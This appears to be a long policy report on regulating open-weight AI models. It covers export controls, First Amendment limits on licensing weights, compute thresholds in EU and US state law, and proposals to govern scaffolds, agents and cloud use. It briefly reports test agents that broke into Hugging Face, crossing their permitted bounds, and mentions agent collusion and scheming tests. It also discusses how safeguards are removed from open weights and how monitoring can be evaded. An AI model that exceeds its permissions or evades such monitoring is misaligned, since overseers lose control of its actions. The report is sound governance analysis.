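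Controls on the use of a hosted model also have a weakness. When a foreign customer asks Claude a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's or its host's computers and only text crosses the border, so the government has to argue that this text, or the ability to obtain it, is the export. If that argument succeeds, the controls could cover many harmless conversations along with a few dangerous ones.

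The exemption for published material has exceptions. American rules still control files for printing certain guns, even after someone has posted them online, and the Commerce Department could try to write a similar exception for model weights. In January 2025, the department issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the largest closed models but not open weights. The Trump administration abandoned the whole rule that May.

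A new exception could stop an American company from posting weights and make American hosting sites remove them, but it would do little about copies already abroad. For a model such as GLM-5.2, the practical opportunity to intervene comes much earlier, when the developer is buying chips or collecting answers from American models. Controls at that stage might delay the next model or make it more expensive, though DeepSeek and s1 showed that a developer with a good starting model can gain a lot from a little additional training.

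### Licensing weights under the First Amendment

The government could instead require American developers to obtain a licence before publishing weights. This would be difficult if publishing weights counts as speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers that question unresolved and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

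The closest precedents concern encryption software. In the 1990s the government required a licence to post such software online because it regarded posting as export. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rule, and in 1999 a three-judge appeals panel ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the licence requirement before the larger panel reached a decision. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

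It is harder to argue that weights are expressive than that source code is. A programmer can read source code and understand the author's method, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way, and most people download weights to run them. But researchers also publish weights to share their results, and other researchers study them to learn how models work. A court might also treat a developer's choices about what a model says as expressive.

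Even if weights are speech, the government can regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted the program's function and not any idea it expressed. A rule about a model's ability to break into computers could rely on the same reasoning, though a rule about the political opinions a model expresses could not.

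A licence raises an additional problem because it stops publication in advance. American courts are particularly suspicious of such *prior restraints*. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a board that had to approve films before anyone could show them, the Supreme Court required strict procedures. Applied to weights, that decision and later ones suggest that a licensing system would need:

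- specific written standards, so that officials can't reject a model for reasons unrelated to danger
- a short deadline for the decision
- a duty on the government to go to court and prove its case if it wants to prevent publication
- a prompt ruling by a judge

Not every licensing law has to meet all these requirements, and courts have been more flexible about rules unrelated to the content of speech. Still, a licensing system that met the requirements would be much more likely to survive a court challenge.

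The requirements are easier to meet when the danger can be demonstrated. If government testers fine-tune a model as an attacker would and it reaches a dangerous level, they can show a judge the result. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss is an example of this kind of testing. It is much harder to prove that a currently safe model will become dangerous through a method nobody has invented yet. A strict burden of proof would therefore make safety buffers harder to justify. Congress could partly avoid this problem by writing a margin into the licensing standard, but the government would then have to defend its size, and existing measurements of later capability gains vary widely.

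A short deadline also makes careful testing difficult, since a hacking test may take days and a serious biological assessment can take months. The government may not want to reveal dangerous test results in open court, so judges would need a way to examine them in private while giving the developer a fair chance to respond.

Z.ai has little claim to First Amendment protection for what it does in China, but Americans have a right to receive information from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. American users could cite that case against a ban on downloading GLM-5.2, but they would first have to persuade a court that its weights are speech.

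### China's position on its own open models

All three open-weight models that led in hacking ability between June and September came from Chinese companies, so decisions in China may affect the supply of open weights more than an American licence would. Xi Jinping has supported open weights while stressing "human control" over AI. Graham Webster of Stanford University says China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology, according to The Next Web.

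The clearest sign of restraint so far is that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it gave selected partners early access. This was a change for Z.ai, which had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. But two weeks is very little time for defenders to find and repair flaws, and Anthropic's tests suggest that the safeguards were still weak when the delay ended. The delay was also Z.ai's own decision, so it is poor evidence that the Chinese government intends to limit open releases.

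Z.ai's commercial position could make it more cautious about releasing open weights. It went public in January 2026, and CAISI puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million and its market value in July 2026 at about $65 billion. Investors who paid that much may eventually want Z.ai to charge for its best models instead of giving them away. But its founder, Jie Tang, has announced that he intends to release an open model that competes directly with Anthropic's Fable 5 before the end of 2026.

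## Training-compute thresholds in European and American state law

A government that wants to influence an open-weight release has to act before the weights are public, so it needs to identify in advance which models deserve attention. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all rely on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. This measure identifies most of the largest models, but it is a poor guide to what happens when someone cheaply improves one of them.

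### Why lawmakers count computation

For several years developers got better models mainly by training bigger ones on more data. Training compute combines model size and data in one number, since it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe training compute as an imperfect proxy for capability but the most suitable one at present, partly because developers can estimate it fairly easily.

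Companies can also estimate training compute before there is a model to test, because they have to reserve chips for a large run. Caputo adds that large runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, which helps governments find the few companies able to carry them out. A threshold based on dangerous abilities has neither advantage, because testers need a finished model and may fail to bring out what it can do.

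### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act covers *general-purpose* models, which can do many tasks. The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses *systemic risk*, meaning it could cause serious and widespread harm, for example to public health or security.

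The *provider*, usually the company that develops the model and offers it under its own name, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is well behind the most advanced ones, but it must supply the evidence and can't rely on its safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

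When a provider improves its own model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model at a later stage, so the provider of a systemic-risk model has to keep reassessing it, however little computation the improvement used. If GLM-5.2 is a systemic-risk model, Z.ai had to consider the added risk when it fine-tuned the model into GLM-5.3. The Act also applies to foreign companies, and uploading a model to a public site for download in the EU can count as putting it on the market.

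### The open-source exemption

Providers of open-source models do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

In *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, De Gregorio (2025) complained that the Act left "free and open-source" ambiguous. If the term required developers to publish their training data, most open-weight models would not qualify. The Commission's guidelines, published two months later, require public weights and information about the model's design and use, but not the training data. The guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require large users to get a separate licence.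 DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which has neither restriction.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone other than the original provider who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other.

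The Commission's draft proposed a fixed limit of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. The final rule uses a relative limit because the same fine-tuning takes more computation on a large model than on a small one. It is also far more lenient than the draft towards anyone modifying a large model.

The size of the gap is easy to estimate. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Suppose a model with 32 billion parameters, the size of the one used for s1, was trained on 18 trillion tokens:

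6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

One third of that is about 1.2 × 10²⁴. Now suppose someone fine-tunes it on 1,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each and goes through them five times, which makes 25 million tokens:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (25 × 10⁶) ≈ 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

| Change to the model | Training compute | Compared with the one-third limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on 25 million tokens | 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | About 240,000 times below |
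| Fine-tuning on 25 billion tokens | 5 × 10²¹ FLOP | About 240 times below |
| Further training on 6 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | At the limit |
| A new scaffold | None | No comparison possible |
| Longer reasoning or more attempts | None | No comparison possible |

The fine-tuning in the first row would have fallen below even the draft limit by a factor of about 600. Yet s1 used a run of about this size to roughly double its starting model's score on competition maths.

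Larger efforts can also stay under the limit. DeepSeek estimates that R1, R1-Zero and the fine-tuning data took about 147,000 chip-hours. The same effort spent on gpt-oss-120b would be around 7% of the 2.1 million chip-hours that OpenAI reports for its final training run, if chip-hours are a fair substitute for FLOP. Reaching the one-third limit would cost about $1.4 million at $2 a chip-hour. The well-funded attacker in OpenAI's worst-case test could afford that, but is unlikely to file the required documents with the Commission.

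The one-third rule can also let a modified model cross the main threshold without making the modifier a provider. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total is above 10²⁵, but the addition is less than a third of the original, so the second company is not a provider under the rule. The European Commission could still intervene, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the guidelines aren't legally binding. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* tells developers that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", and most will reasonably rely on that.

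Distillation is also largely left out of the count. A provider checking whether a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP must include the computation used to generate any private training data, including discarded answers, but can leave out the computation used to train the teacher model. A small model can therefore gain abilities from a very large one while only a small part of the computation behind those abilities counts toward the threshold.

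### What the original provider still has to do

The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This suggests that providers should foresee the effects of at least some smaller modifications. For a systemic-risk model, the original provider's tests are then the main protection against improvements that take little compute.

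The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets more detailed duties for companies that sign it. Under its safety chapter, companies testing systemic-risk models must elicit capabilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, using methods such as fine-tuning, scaffolds and extra computation. They must also allow a safety margin for later gains in capability and monitor the model after release. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is the kind of elicitation this duty requires.

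Monitoring is much less useful once people run their own copies of a model, an objection De Gregorio made to the third draft of the Code. A developer can still learn of a published fine-tuning method through monitoring and use that knowledge in the next release.

The Code is voluntary, but the Commission expects non-signatories to explain how else they meet the Act's requirements, and they may face more requests for information and for access to their models. With signatories, the Commission mainly checks whether they follow the Code, and it may take their commitments into account when setting a fine.

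The duties took effect in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, evaluating models itself, requiring safeguards or a recall, and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, including R1, have until August 2027 to comply. A recall cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. The provider duties also generally do not apply to someone who makes a dangerous version of a model with compute well below the one-third limit.

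### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. It defines a *frontier model* as a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A developer that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations in pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ afterwards has therefore made a frontier model.

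It matters who does the fine-tuning, because a *frontier developer* is someone who has trained or started training a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations on it. On the natural reading, a person who downloads such a model and fine-tunes it with 5 × 10¹⁸ operations is not a frontier developer, even though other people spent more than 10²⁶ operations training it. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) is more cautious and advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether they are covered.

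New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. The amending bill published by the New York State Senate (2026) defines a frontier model and a frontier developer in almost the same words as California's law.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main threshold | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, presumed systemic risk | Over 10²⁶ operations |
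| Developer's own later training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning by someone else | Usually creates duties only above a third of the original compute | Probably creates duties only if that person used over 10²⁶ operations |
| Distilled models | No separate category; the teacher's training doesn't count | No separate category |
| Who must report | The provider | Frontier developers, with most duties limited to those whose revenue exceeds $500 million |

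Every frontier developer must publish a basic report on a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Only large frontier developers, those whose annual revenue, including affiliates, is above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments.

The revenue test excludes some important companies. According to CAISI's figures, Z.ai earned about a fifth of the threshold in 2025. Unless its affiliates' revenue makes up the difference, it would not be a large frontier developer in 2026, even if it had trained GLM-5.3 with more than 10²⁶ operations.

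The state laws do require the original developer to publish a new report before or when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, however little computation the modification took. But large developers set their own criteria for what counts as substantial. A company could include a new scaffold that sharply improves a model's hacking ability, or it could count only changes to the weights.

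Both laws count publishing weights as deployment, since they define the term to include making a model available for modification, copying or combination with other software. Their definition of catastrophic risk also contains a version of the marginal-risk test, because it excludes information that people could get in similar form from a public source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's model, to show that information was already available. This would prevent part of the problem seen with gpt-oss, where each new open model made the next one look less risky.

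### What New York removed

New York's original act, signed in December 2025, addressed later improvements to models more directly. It covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Under the bill text from the New York State Senate, developers also had to explain how they tested whether someone could modify a model, combine it with other software or use it to create another model in a dangerous way.

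Neither provision is in the amended definitions or the new list of framework requirements. The amendment also removed a yearly independent audit and a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The distillation clause would have missed cheaply distilled models such as s1 anyway. Losing the testing requirement matters more, because it applied before release, regardless of the cost of later modifications.

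### Illinois

Illinois adopted SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California and New York. It should therefore treat fine-tuning and distillation in much the same way as those states' laws do. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that developers must make disclosures when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model.

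The main addition in Illinois's law is the audit requirement that New York dropped. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. An auditor could check whether a company reassessed a model after improving it, but a compliance audit won't reveal what outsiders have done with a published copy.

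### SB 1047

California had earlier tried to regulate modifications directly. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, costing more than $10 million, to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model and taken on the developer's duties. The fine-tuning in the worked example uses about one six-millionth of that compute.

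Below that level, the original developer kept some responsibility for modified versions. An early draft, as summarised by the California Legislature, went further and would have required a developer seeking an exemption to rule out hazardous capabilities while allowing for "a reasonable margin for safety and the possibility of posttraining modifications". It did not specify the size of that margin.

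De Gregorio objects that rules like SB 1047's place a disproportionate burden on open-weight developers, who can't see or control what other people do with their models. This is a strong objection to holding them responsible for every later misuse, but a weaker one to requiring them to test foreseeable modifications before publication, which they can still do.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered.

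### The defence of high thresholds

Most fine-tuning is harmless, and much of it is cheap. If a run the size of s1's made someone a provider, the paperwork would cost far more than the training, and students and small companies would probably give up or ignore the law. The Commission says its high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without an excessive burden. For developers above the threshold, the Commission limits the documentation duties to the modification.

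Regulators have limited time, and an office that received a report on every fine-tuned model would have difficulty finding the few that mattered. In SB 53's findings, the legislature gave a similar reason for focusing on the most advanced systems and sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. But it also acknowledged that models from such companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that it may then need to pass another law.

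These are good arguments against putting full provider duties on everyone who changes a model, but they don't show that the size of a modification reliably indicates its danger. Training on a small set of well-chosen tasks might greatly improve a model's hacking ability, while training on six trillion tokens of ordinary web text might barely affect it.

A threshold based on original training has a similar weakness. Assuming each chip averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the final training run for gpt-oss-120b took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is below the European and American thresholds, although compute used to generate private synthetic data could raise the total counted under European rules. OpenAI still thought the model capable enough to need a worst-case test in biology and hacking.

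A fixed threshold can also become too broad. Only a few models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, but analysts cited in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of the later models may be unremarkable, while a smaller, more efficient model could be more dangerous and remain outside the law.

### Capability triggers

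De Gregorio would base controls on specific dangerous abilities that a model has demonstrated, such as reliably producing working attacks on critical software flaws. Regulators could then raise or lower the compute threshold if test results justified it. Capability-based controls would treat a fine-tuned model and a model in a better scaffold the same way if both reached the same level of capability.

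A rule based on tested abilities would also be harder to apply. Developers couldn't know before training whether it would cover them. A company that tested carelessly might find no dangerous ability and so avoid the duties, while a more thorough competitor would have to comply. Small developers would have to pay for tests to learn whether the law applied to them. Outsiders can't run some of the best biology tests because the questions aren't public.

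Using both measures could limit these drawbacks. Compute would determine which original developers must test their models after realistic attempts to improve them, and the results would determine what safeguards they need. For modifiers, the law could ignore ordinary fine-tuning and require tests only from those who deliberately train a model for hacking or sensitive biology and then publish it. Some modifiers would evade this rule, but it would cover legitimate companies and researchers, whose published models other people could misuse.

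Caputo suggests that regulators also monitor data, the computation used to run models, and advances in training methods. Monitoring these would give earlier warning of improvements that training compute does not reflect, but they are harder to measure. Data for a powerful fine-tuning run can fit on an ordinary laptop, and a new method may be only a few pages of text.

The EU already has a limited capability trigger, because the Commission can designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to a candidate. This could work well when a company releases an unusually capable small model, but it is much less useful against an anonymous upload, where there is no identifiable provider to carry out the resulting duties.

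California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It recommends whether to update them but can't change the law itself. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The first two considerations favour a compute threshold, even if the department concludes that capability would be a better measure of danger.

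## The Google DeepMind and GovAI proposal to govern more than the model

Compute thresholds and capability triggers both tie regulatory duties to a model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such rules are becoming less effective because more of the improvement in capabilities now happens outside the model, often after the developer has finished its tests. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind and the other two at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They ran no experiments and rely on other people's results.

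They use the term *model-level governance* for measures that depend on what a particular model can do, such as testing it for dangerous abilities, protecting its weights from theft or training it to refuse harmful requests. These measures work if the developer can find the dangerous abilities before release and then do something about them. Goemans and colleagues describe three ways this can fail:

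- *Elicitation failure*: the developer's tests don't bring out abilities that users later get from the model.
- *Mitigation failure*: the developer finds a dangerous ability but can't make it safe.
- *Overhang cost*: missing an ability does more harm than it used to. (An overhang is the gap between what a model has shown in tests and what people could get out of it.)

The proposal concentrates on elicitation failure. For open weights, mitigation failure is at least as serious, because even a developer who finds every dangerous ability can't yet add a safeguard that users are unable to remove.

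### Inference, systems and restricted assets

*Non-model gains* are improvements that come from neither pre-training nor standard post-training. Goemans and colleagues divide them into three types.

*Inference gain* comes from using more computation when the model runs. One of the proposal's examples is Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small open-weight model that learned the Manufactoria puzzles. It performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it repeatedly combined its own attempts into better ones. Model-level governance largely assumes that closed models, which their developers can control, stay ahead of open ones. If an attacker can close the gap by running an open model for longer, they don't need to get past a closed model's safeguards.

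*Systems gain* comes from scaffolds, tools, elaborate prompts and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. One example is Big Sleep, Google's agent for finding software flaws, which gave its model a code browser and a debugger. Such gains are often cheap to achieve, and once someone publishes a scaffold, anyone can copy it.

*Asset gain* comes from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as an intelligence agency's list of undisclosed software flaws. To show that the effect could be large, the proposal cites Davidson and colleagues' finding that specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation. This is weak evidence about secret data, because they took their cases from published research and considered some of their largest estimates implausible.

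The boundary around "the model" is unclear. Narrow fine-tuning counts as a systems gain even though it changes the weights, while the reinforcement learning a developer does before release counts as part of the model. Z.ai's fine-tuning of GLM-5.2 to make GLM-5.3 could fit either description. A regulator mainly needs to know whether an improvement came before or after the tests that justified the release.

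How much the rules have weakened depends on how large these gains are, which is unclear from the examples. After OpenAI's post-training, METR raised GPT-4's score by only 8 points, while Tencent's scaffold apparently raised GLM-5.1's score on a hacking benchmark by 15 points. Goemans and colleagues call for better measurements.

They also expect other sources of gain to matter later. A model that controls a robot can cause physical harm, and large numbers of interacting models may fail in ways that nobody could predict from testing one. A model that keeps learning after release will differ from the version that testers examined. Most current language models don't keep learning, partly because learning new tasks tends to make them worse at old ones.

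### Testing for what a given attacker could get

As methods of eliciting capabilities multiply, it becomes harder to determine the most a model could ever do. Goemans and colleagues say developers increasingly estimate instead what an actor with given resources could elicit over a given period, and they suggest basing the standard for testing on that estimate.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why resources and time matter. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 0.5% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and the attacker can tell when one has worked.

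| Attacker's budget | Cost per attempt | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | $2 | 50 | 22% |
| $2,000 | $2 | 1,000 | 99% |
| $100, after prices fall by 90% | $0.20 | 500 | 92% |

The model is the same in every row, so whether it can do the task has no single answer. A developer has to decide which attackers to consider and how far ahead to look. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it considered an attacker with millions of dollars. Deciding how far ahead to look is harder for open weights. The developer of a closed model can look ahead to its next scheduled test, but published weights remain available indefinitely.

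Developers could also work with others to improve their tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have already collaborated on evaluating whether models behave as intended. National security agencies could help build tests that include restricted assets, although developers might learn little from the results about what a different agency could do with different secrets.

Goemans and colleagues also want developers to retest models already in use when new methods appear. Developers could look for such methods on agent leaderboards, GitHub, preprint sites and social media, and share information about attackers with one another. They would find a public recipe such as s1's this way, but not a method that a criminal group keeps secret. The proposal also doesn't specify how large a reported gain has to be before a developer must act. If a model's weights have been published, developers can use a bad result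 only to warn defenders and inform the next release.

Since testers can't try everything, the last proposal is to forecast how much improvement people could still get from a model. Inference gains look easiest to forecast because performance often rises in a regular way with computation. A tester might measure success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts and extend the curve. Gains from scaffolds are less predictable, and even today's gains from restricted assets are difficult to measure. The paper concedes that safety decisions can't yet rest on such forecasts, so for now they could at most help a developer choose a safety buffer.

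### What company policies promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* shows how far written policies were from this standard in 2025. Researchers at SaferAI scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. The median overall score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest at 34%. Four of the criteria are close to what Goemans and colleagues recommend.

| What the policy should cover | Highest score | Google DeepMind | Companies at 10% or below |
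| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Why the testers' efforts match those of likely attackers | OpenAI, 90% | 50% | 5 of 12 |
| How often the company will retest | Anthropic, 100% | 10% | 7 of 12 |
| How post-training enhancements affect assessments | Anthropic and Microsoft, 50% | 25% | 7 of 12 |
| Outside changes in risk, such as cheaper elicitation | Google DeepMind, 50% | 50% | 10 of 12 |

A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. OpenAI scored 90% for matching attackers' efforts but 0% for its retesting schedule. The South Korean company Naver scored 90% for its schedule, which requires a test every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, but 0% for its methods. Frequent tests with weak methods may miss the same ability each time.

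Microsoft promised to retest models at least every six months to account for better fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic's schedule used both elapsed time and added training computation as triggers for retesting. The time trigger matters for scaffolds because a new scaffold adds no training computation and so wouldn't set off the other trigger.

Google DeepMind's policy became vaguer in September 2025. The earlier version listed what monitoring after release would draw on, including misuse incidents and continued testing. The new one referred only to "post-market monitoring" and said the company might update its safety arguments if it thought this necessary, where the old one had said it would. *Position*, most of whose authors work at Google DeepMind, therefore recommends more than the company had promised in writing.

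SaferAI's scores measure promises, which a company may exceed or fail to keep. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 revision, which removed the company's commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to restore that commitment, but praises its "strong elicitation" in tests of autonomous research and scheming. None of the nine companies in the index earned better than a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Those grades also cover governance, transparency and other matters, so they are a weak measure of retesting.

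METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation and a timetable for tests, including tests after deployment, among the features company policies share. Companies seem to accept these practices in principle, but most have not said when or how they would retest.

### Options beyond the model

Better testing still leaves most of the work to the model's developer. Goemans and colleagues therefore consider four other places to apply rules, along with preparing society for misuse that still occurs. The table gives an assessment of each option, including how it applies to someone who runs open weights on their own hardware.

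| Option | Who acts | What it could catch | Open weights on private hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System governance | Companies that build unusually capable products on a model | A scaffold that makes a model much better at hacking | Works only if the builder is known and complies |
| Entity governance | AI companies and their regulators | A risky upgrade that nobody reviewed | Can affect the developer's decision to publish, but not later use |
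| Agent governance | Agent developers and the services that agents use | Agents that exceed their permissions or collude | Other people's services can refuse an agent, but its user can remove built-in limits |
| Cloud governance | Companies that rent out chips or host models | Large-scale misuse on rented computers | Doesn't work |
| Societal resilience | Governments, infrastructure operators, laboratory suppliers | Attacks in progress, or attempts to get materials | Works |

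*System governance* is meant for products that are much more capable than the model they are built on, such as an advanced coding assistant made by a company other than the model's developer. It would not cover most products built on AI models, such as language-learning apps and customer-service assistants, because they rarely do anything dangerous that the underlying model can't. The company that builds a covered product would test it and add safeguards, as model developers do now, and the model's developer could help by explaining what its own tests did and didn't cover.

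The proposal acknowledges that regulators would struggle to find these builders among very many companies. Regulators could start with the benchmark results that companies advertise, but a builder that wanted to avoid the duties could choose not to advertise its results. If a builder publishes its code, users can run the system without the builder's safeguards, so publication norms for hacking agents matter here too.

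*Entity governance* regulates the company as a whole. It covers internal reporting channels, risk committees and safety staff, and in stricter versions a company would need to register or get permission to operate. A company might have to do an extra review before offering a model with longer reasoning or a new scaffold. This duty would apply even if the upgrade took very little computation, which avoids the main weakness of the compute thresholds in existing statutes.

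Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is hard to apply to open weights and decentralised development, where no single company is responsible. Compliance could also become a formality, and a licence requirement could protect large companies from new competitors.

*Agent governance* covers what people let AI agents do and how agents interact with one another. Developers could limit an agent's access and give it a unique identifier, and researchers could test groups of agents for collusion or poor coordination. The agents that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests in July crossed the sort of boundary these rules are meant to enforce. An attacker who runs an open model can leave the identifier off. Services could still refuse agents that lack one, but that wouldn't stop an attacker who gets in through a software flaw.

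*Cloud governance* could work because heavy inference scaling needs a lot of chips, which many attackers would have to rent. Cloud companies could verify customers' identities, scan some activity for signs of misuse or look for unusual patterns of computation. The authors think these signals work best in combination. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 of a provider's million customers are attackers, and a scan flags 99% of attackers and 1% of everyone else. It flags 99 attackers and about 10,000 innocent customers, so only about 1% of those flagged are attackers. If a second, independent signal flags 90% of those attackers and 1% of those innocent customers, about 89 attackers and 100 innocent customers remain, so nearly half of the customers flagged by both signals are attackers.

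In practice, the signals of legitimate and malicious use would overlap. A security company looking for flaws in its clients' software may use as much computation as an attacker and do similar-looking work. Verified identities would help the provider tell them apart, but critics say collecting them conflicts with privacy rules. When customers rent bare hardware and run their own model, scanning the content may also require technical advances. Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable.

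Cloud governance could catch some misuse of open-weight models on rented chips. But gpt-oss-120b runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, so someone who owns one can run the model without a cloud provider.

*Societal resilience* means reducing the harm when other measures fail. It is the only one of the five options that works equally well wherever the model runs. Someone who gets dangerous biological advice from a model running on a home computer still needs materials. The US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen orders, but this requirement doesn't bind other buyers.

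*Beyond the Binary*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), offers a longer list of preparations, including national teams that track AI-assisted attacks, closer oversight of laboratory equipment, and exercises that combine cyberattacks with biological threats. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI. But they take time, and hospitals that already struggle to install security updates may not be ready before the next strong open model appears.

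### Two objections

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still limits what a system can do, however good the scaffold. They accept that many impressive systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. But they reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the most capable systems still depend on the best models.

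The reply is right about the number of people, which is an important part of the risk, but it gives less support to the paper's suggestion that controls on models may bring diminishing returns. A scaffold is only useful to an attacker who has a good enough model, and according to the paper, complex systems can gain more from better models. Publishing a strong model then becomes more consequential, since each new scaffold adds to what people can do with it. The ARC-AGI-2 results also support the objection, because a single newer model later beat Land's elaborate combination of older ones.

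The other objection is that the alternatives are premature or infeasible, and that pursuing all of them would spread limited resources thinly. Goemans and colleagues answer that they don't expect every option to work immediately, and that governments would be unprepared if they waited for model-level governance to fail. This is a good argument for research, and their recommendations are suitably modest: better measurements, more monitoring and forecasting, and studies of whether the other options are feasible.

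The reply is much weaker as a case for new legal duties. A regulator with a small staff has to choose among the options, but the paper doesn't rank them by cost or likely benefit. Retesting closed models and screening DNA orders could expand now, because some companies already do both. Cloud monitoring would need new technology and perhaps new law, and would still miss people who own their chips.

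The authors' employers have interests in the outcome. Google develops closed models, runs a cloud business and builds agents, so most of the options would affect it. Putting duties on companies that build on its models could relieve it of some responsibility, while cloud monitoring would add to its costs. The authors acknowledge that licensing could favour established companies, which include Google.

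Google's public proposals still concentrate on frontier models. Its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* treats their national-security risks separately from the economic and social effects of widely used AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Google wants an industry-funded frontier regulator, supervised by a federal agency, to oversee audits before release. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* reports that Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, has called for a US standards body that would update its evaluations regularly and address vulnerabilities before and after release. His proposal is closer than Google's to the retesting his employees recommend.

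### Grading the release of weights

CFG's main control applies when a developer decides whether to publish a model's weights. A consensus statement from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) had rejected the idea of rigid "pro-open" and "anti-open" camps. CFG goes further and proposes that developers earn wider release by demonstrating safety.

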